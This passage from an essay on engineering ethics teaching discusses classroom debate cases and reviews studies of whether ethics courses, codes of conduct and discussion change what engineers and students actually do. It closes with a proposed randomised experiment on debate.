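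Giving each side equal time doesn't always solve this, because the evidence may favor one side. Niemiec advises choosing motions with a similar number of arguments on each side, which makes for a fair contest. But one of the sample motions, that the COVID-19 pandemic increased security in cyberspace, is largely a question of fact. If the evidence clearly supports one answer, an audience that hears four good speakers on each side may leave thinking that experts are evenly split. Having a similar number of arguments also doesn't make the two sides equally strong, since one strong argument can outweigh six weak ones.

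Teachers can avoid much of this by settling the facts before the debate starts. In a debate about shop cameras, they could hand out the measured error rates for light- and dark-skinned faces and ask what shops should do about them, instead of letting one team deny that the difference exists. Some values should be settled beforehand too. Class and colleagues ask students to debate what human dignity requires of Ansgar and his colleagues, not whether it matters.

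### When speakers have something to lose

A student who plays Sabine and refuses to build the weapon risks a poor mark or an awkward moment in front of friends. These are real worries at 20, but an engineer in Sabine's position risks more. She might lose her job if her manager doesn't approve the transfer, or get a reputation for being difficult, which would last longer than a student's embarrassment or worry about a mark.

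Class and colleagues similarly write that working engineers usually have no place, time or suitable people for conversations about harms, and that a very competitive workplace makes such conversations almost impossible. Most engineers therefore settle these questions by themselves and get little practice in discussing them. A course can give students that practice before they first have to explain an objection to an impatient manager, but it can't give them the time or people to discuss harms at work.

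Teachers can bring some of the pressure into the classroom. In one Harvard session, students played developers who had to decide whether to redesign a website for people with disabilities, knowing they might have to do the work in their own time. In the killbot session, the teacher could hand Ansgar's group a loan statement and tell Sabine's group that the civilian division has no vacancies. A sixth group could play a manager who needs an answer by Friday and will hold any delay against whoever caused it.

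Classroom cases are also unrealistic because everyone reads the same two pages. A teacher can turn one into a hidden profile by giving each group a fact that the others don't have. Ingo's group might learn that the company tested the software only in dry weather, while the soldier's group might learn that the vehicles will patrol in a region with heavy fog. The class will see the danger only if both groups share what they know, and Ingo's group has a reason not to.

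Some companies could use the same cases with their own staff. Class and colleagues suggest using them in staff meetings or in small groups that already meet to discuss research papers. An invented case lets an engineer raise a worry without accusing anyone in the room. But as with the card game "What Could Go Wrong?", this openness may not carry over to real projects. For example, engineers discussing Ansgar's weapon are likely to speak less freely once somebody points out that it resembles a product their company is about to launch.

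## Do ethics courses, codes and discussion change what engineers do?

A student who argues well in class about an invented weapon may still say nothing about a real product a few years later. Four things have to happen before a classroom debate improves a shop camera. Someone on the camera team has to notice that the test photographs contain few dark-skinned faces. She has to reason about the consequences, such as which shoppers guards would wrongly stop, and whether they justify a delay. Then she has to speak up, and the team has to change the product.

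Researchers can study noticing and reasoning with a questionnaire, but they need a company's help to find out why a product changed. Many have measured whether engineers say they care, which is an even earlier step.

### Four years of engineering school

Erin Cech, a sociologist with a degree in electrical engineering, followed students at four American colleges through their engineering degrees. In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), she reported that their concern for public welfare fell significantly. The study included 326 students, according to Glessmer (2025). Cech asked how important they found their professional and ethical responsibilities, understanding the consequences of technology, and understanding how people use machines. She also measured their "social consciousness", which covers aims such as helping people in need.

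The students answered in their first year and again in their third or fourth, and those who took engineering jobs answered once more 18 months after graduating. All four measures fell. A summary of *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education* adds that interest didn't return among those who became engineers, and the four colleges differed little, although two of them taught in innovative ways.

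*Trained to Disengage?* (Cech 2010) reports the size of the drop in an earlier version of the study, with 245 students. On a scale from 1 to 5, the importance they gave to understanding how people use machines fell from 4.28 in their first year to 3.55 in their third. Their score for professional and ethical responsibilities fell only from 4.31 to 4.19, so they still thought ethics was important. But engineers who don't think about how people will use their work are unlikely to notice much that could go wrong with it.

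Cech blames a "culture of disengagement". In NSPE's *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (2014), she says that three beliefs support it, and that students absorb them as they learn to be engineers:

- Engineers can and should keep politics and culture out of technical work.
- Technical and social skills are separate, and technical skills are worth more.
- Talented and hard-working people succeed, so people who do badly have themselves to blame, and engineers needn't concern themselves with it.

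Cech didn't compare these students with students of history or nursing, who may also become less idealistic between 18 and 22. The engineering students also started near the top of the scale, so their scores had more room to fall than to rise. Her evidence against the engineering programmes is that students' concern fell less if they thought their programme stressed ethics and social issues. But in the 2010 version, this perception, college and gender together explained at most about 6 percent of the variation in how much students changed. Students who care about ethics may also notice more of it in their courses.

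### More interest, for a while

Cech suggested putting questions about public welfare into ordinary homework and tests and grading the answers, which is roughly what embedded ethics does. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) summarises several evaluations of embedded ethics, which mostly rely on what students say about themselves.

In "Embedding ethics in computer science courses: Does it work?" (2022), Horton and colleagues reported that after an ethics module in a technical course, first-year students scored higher on a questionnaire about their interest in ethics and technology and their confidence in dealing with ethical problems. A year later, Horton's team found the same benefit from a first module, but several modules in one semester didn't raise confidence any further. Scores dropped between semesters, and another module restored them to their earlier level.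 After Harvard's pilot, 85 percent of students agreed that the ethics session had made them more interested in the moral issues it covered.

The Harvard teachers wanted students to make a habit of asking ethical questions, but Horton's scores rose and then fell, which looks more like the effect of a reminder that wears off. Confidence is also a doubtful goal, because a student who has just discovered how hard the killbot case is might reasonably feel less confident than before.

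### A boss who falsifies data

Researchers have to ask people who are already at work to find out whether training has a lasting effect. For their 2022 paper, *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals' Reasoning*, Cech and Finelli surveyed 120 employed engineers in the United States. They recruited the engineers through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. On average, the engineers had finished their latest degree about nine years earlier. Thirty-two percent remembered being taught about ethical responsibilities as undergraduates, 29 percent about the effects of engineering design on society, and 19 percent about responsibilities to public welfare.

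Each engineer then imagined working on a phone camera that recognises faces and being the only one to discover that the boss was falsifying data to make the division look good. Cech and Finelli randomly gave each engineer one of four versions, in which the boss lied about toxic materials, whether the camera worked equally well on light and dark skin, access for disabled people, or reports of sexual harassment. The engineers rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5.

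Those who remembered training were less likely to call the problem irrelevant to their work, by 0.8 to 1 point depending on the kind of training. The results on reporting the problem were weaker. Engineers trained in public welfare were about half a point less likely to say that reporting was outside their comfort zone, or that colleagues might respect them less for it, but neither difference was statistically significant. Trained engineers were also less inclined to agree that "this happens all the time in organizations". Cech and Finelli count this as a good sign, because people who agree may be playing the problem down. But they also cite a study in which nearly three quarters of engineers had seen or been involved in an ethical dilemma at work, so some who agreed may just have been realistic.

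Cech and Finelli assigned the dilemmas at random, so they can fairly conclude that the subject of a dilemma affects how engineers respond. Engineers were less comfortable reporting lies about harassment or disabled access than lies about toxic materials. Cech and Finelli did not randomise training, so they can't conclude that it also has an effect. An engineer who cared about the public at 19 may have chosen more ethics courses, or may remember them better. To separate the effect of a course from the kind of person who takes it, researchers would have to assign the course by lottery.

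A later survey, *Learning to prioritize the public good*, asked a representative sample of American engineers about things they had done. Those who had learned about public welfare in engineering classes were more likely to have noticed ethical issues at work and to have acted on something that concerned them. Training elsewhere in college, at work or in professional societies made comparatively little difference. This is modest evidence that the classes matter, since people who just like ethics would probably get training in several places, and all of it would then show a similar link. But the survey relies on engineers' memories, and engineers weren't randomly assigned to the classes.

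### Reading the ACM code

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was built on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was built on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code, and could open the full text.

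Everyone then made 11 decisions, most of them based on dilemmas that programmers had described in an online forum. For each, they could pick one of two actions or say they were unsure. The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. One case resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars cut their pollution only when it detected an official test. Of the 49 professionals who saw the code of ethics, 21 said they would write such software, as did 21 of the 56 who didn't see it.

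Codes could still be useful despite this result. The comparison group had also just read that the company valued ethics, so McNamara and colleagues tested only what the code added to a general reminder. Their groups were also small, so they would usually have missed the effect if the code had changed the choice of one professional in ten on a question. The largest gap among professionals, 21 percentage points on a question about intellectual property, wasn't significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Participants also answered alone, whereas supporters of codes often want engineers to discuss them.

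In the study by McNamara and colleagues, 19 of the students also mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards. None of them had agreed to write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 students had. The researchers suggest that well-known cases might influence developers more than a code does. Nahar and colleagues similarly found that surprising stories helped practitioners identify harms. But McNamara's team didn't randomly assign which students had heard of Volkswagen, and students who follow the news may be more careful anyway.

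### What students bought for lunch

All of these studies rely on what people say. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel looked for direct evidence about behaviour and found only two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of donations to student charities, too few to support a conclusion. So he helped run a larger experiment on purchases, which university tills record automatically.

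In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer divided 1,332 students in four philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read an article arguing that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, got a link to an optional film, and discussed the subject for 50 minutes. The other did the same with the ethics of giving to charity.

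Schwitzgebel predicted that the class wouldn't detectably change what students bought. In earlier research, ethics professors had behaved no better than other professors on measures such as answering students' emails and stealing library books. Cokelet and Singer correctly expected students to buy less meat. The team obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. In the meat group, the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52 percent before the class to 45 percent after it. In the charity group it stayed at 52 percent.

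The sorting into groups was only partly random. The teaching assistants also chose which subject to teach, and everyone who led a discussion on meat was a vegetarian. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, therefore repeated the study with assistants who had varied diets, and showed the film to only about half of the students. They had receipts for only 113 students this time. Those students' share of larger purchases with meat fell from 51 to 42 percent, while the share stayed level among 226 students who weren't in the classes. The film made no detectable difference to students' opinions, though it may have increased the classes' effect on their purchases.

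It is less clear how long such effects last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante in which a class on meat, climate and health reduced economics students' meat purchases from about 58 to 54 percent. Purchases slowly returned to roughly their old level over the academic year. However, Jalil's team followed the students for longer and reported in 2023 that the reduction had lasted three years.

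The meat studies show that a short class can change what some people do when no researcher is watching, so ethics teaching can affect more than what students write in exams. But we can infer little from them about how large the effect would be on engineers at work. A student who decides against a burger can order something else at the same counter. She doesn't need anyone's agreement, her choice won't affect her pay, and she can act on her decision again the next day. The camera engineer may get only one chance to act, in a meeting, and she can't change the product by herself.

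The choice of subject also made an effect easier to find. Most philosophers who write about factory-farmed meat agree that people should eat less of it, so the researchers could expect students to move in that direction. Students in the meat group read only the case against meat, although they heard both sides in the discussion. A debate about face recognition in shops might persuade some engineers to support the cameras and others to oppose them. Average opinion could then stay the same even if half the engineers had changed their minds.

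### Where students apply for work

In May 2026, Abdalla and colleagues published a survey that asked 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States to rank six factors in their job search. Pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns came last, at 5.01. About two thirds of the respondents had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

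The survey also compared students' worries with their applications. If a student was worried about military uses of their work, for example, but had applied to a company with military contracts, the next page gave examples and asked what they thought. Of the students with such a conflict, 55 percent said they were now less likely to apply. One student said they would "take an internship from Satan" to avoid becoming homeless, and others said that pay and prestige mattered more, that every large company does such things, or that somebody else would take the job.

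On military uses, 48 percent of students had no concern at all, so they had no conflict to explain. One respondent said it would be "an honor to serve my country". Applying to a company also doesn't necessarily mean that an engineer has no doubts about its products, because anyone who wants to argue against a product from inside the company has to work there first. If everyone with doubts about military work had avoided Google, fewer people would have signed the letter against Project Maven.

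The survey doesn't show that ethics teaching failed, because nearly all the respondents attended universities that required some. Without an untaught group for comparison, Abdalla and colleagues couldn't rule out that ethics would have ranked even lower without the teaching. The teaching may also have covered the wrong things. Abdalla and colleagues examined ethics syllabuses from the six institutions with the most respondents, and only one treated students as future workers with moral responsibilities of their own.

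Respondents also tended to think that others in computing cared less than they did. While 22 percent were strongly concerned about working for a company that violates people's privacy, only 1 percent thought that strong concern was the typical view in computing. They may have been partly right, since people who volunteer for a survey could be more concerned than most. Where they were wrong, a debate could correct them by showing them what others think, as the card game did for its players. Some students may also hide their concerns. One student who helped with the research asked not to be named, fearing that the subject would hurt their career.

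### From noticing to a changed product

The table shows how far the evidence on courses and codes reaches.

| Step | What the studies found | Did researchers randomly assign the course or code? |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a problem | Engineers trained in class more often say they have noticed ethical issues at work | No |
| Reasoning about it | The ACM code made no detectable difference to choices in invented cases | Yes |
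| Speaking up | Engineers trained in class more often say they have acted on a concern | No |
| Changing a product | No result, because none of these studies measured it | – |

The entry on reasoning overstates what the study measured, because McNamara and colleagues recorded which action people chose, not how they decided. Someone can pick the right answer for a bad reason, or think carefully and still be unsure.

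Courses aren't the only way to help engineers notice problems, either. A computer scientist told Cech about his laboratory's software for recognising facial expressions, which was meant to help autistic children. When a group of high school students visited, several couldn't get it to work, and one said it didn't work on Black people. Everyone in the laboratory was white, and nobody had thought to check. The student didn't need ethics training to find the fault, which is a good argument for including outsiders in a debate.

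Cech and Finelli's *Training Watchdog Engineers* divides the task differently, into recognising a responsibility, knowing how to intervene and being willing to act. The second part is a useful addition because an engineer may see a problem clearly and not know whom to tell. Half of the engineers in their pilot survey agreed that raising concerns about diversity undermines an engineer's credibility. Someone who believes this could do well in an ethics course and still not mention the photographs.

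Some researchers changed their projects after the ethics reviews at ICLR and Stanford. But they wanted a good review or a grant, so their behaviour doesn't show what a course or discussion would do without such pressure.

### An experiment on debate itself

None of these studies separates the effect of debate from the effect of instruction. Students in the first Riverside study read an article, discussed it and could watch a film, while the developers in McNamara's study read a code and didn't discuss it. A better experiment would give everyone the same facts and arguments but let only some of them debate.

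Suppose several universities run a project course in which teams of four build software for a shop camera. The organisers plant some problems in the materials, such as test photographs with few dark-skinned faces and a list of suspects with no expiry date. They then assign teams to three groups by lottery, and each group spends two hours on a session:

- Debate teams meet an engineer from another company and argue with one another about what the camera should do.
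- Reading teams get the transcript of one of these debates and write answers to questions about it.
- Comparison teams have a lesson on an unrelated technical subject.

If the reading teams did better than the comparison teams, the facts and arguments would have helped. Any further gain by the debate teams over the reading teams would come from taking part. An engineer who comes across an old debate online is in much the same position as the reading teams, so if those teams did as well as the debaters, it would be worth publishing good debates even if few people joined in.

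The organisers should choose the moderators for each session by lottery too, so that enthusiasts don't all end up with the debates. They should also mix students with different opinions, to limit group polarisation. Afterwards they could measure each step separately:

- Noticing: each student privately lists the problems with the project before talking to the team again.
- Reasoning: each student writes half a page on how long a face should stay on the list. Markers who don't know the student's group judge how well the answer deals with the best objection to it.
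- Speaking up: an actor playing an impatient manager asks the team whether the camera is ready, and a recording shows whether anyone mentions a planted problem.
- Changing the product: a programmer who doesn't know the team's group checks whether the finished software has an expiry date and whether the team found better photographs.

A second project a year later, with different planted problems and no reminder, would show whether any effect lasted.

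If 30 percent of the reading teams added an expiry date and debate raised this to 45 percent, the experiment would need about 160 teams in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That makes 480 teams, or 1,920 students, which is more than took part at Riverside but possible for several universities over a few years.

Students decide what goes into their own projects, so a course could make debate look more effective than it would be in a company, where a manager can reject an engineer's changes. A large employer could test this by randomly choosing which product teams start monthly debates in January and which start in July, then counting the design changes each team makes before July because of a possible harm. Engineers on the July teams would probably hear about the January debates, and if they fixed their own products as a result, the comparison would understate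 the debates' effect.
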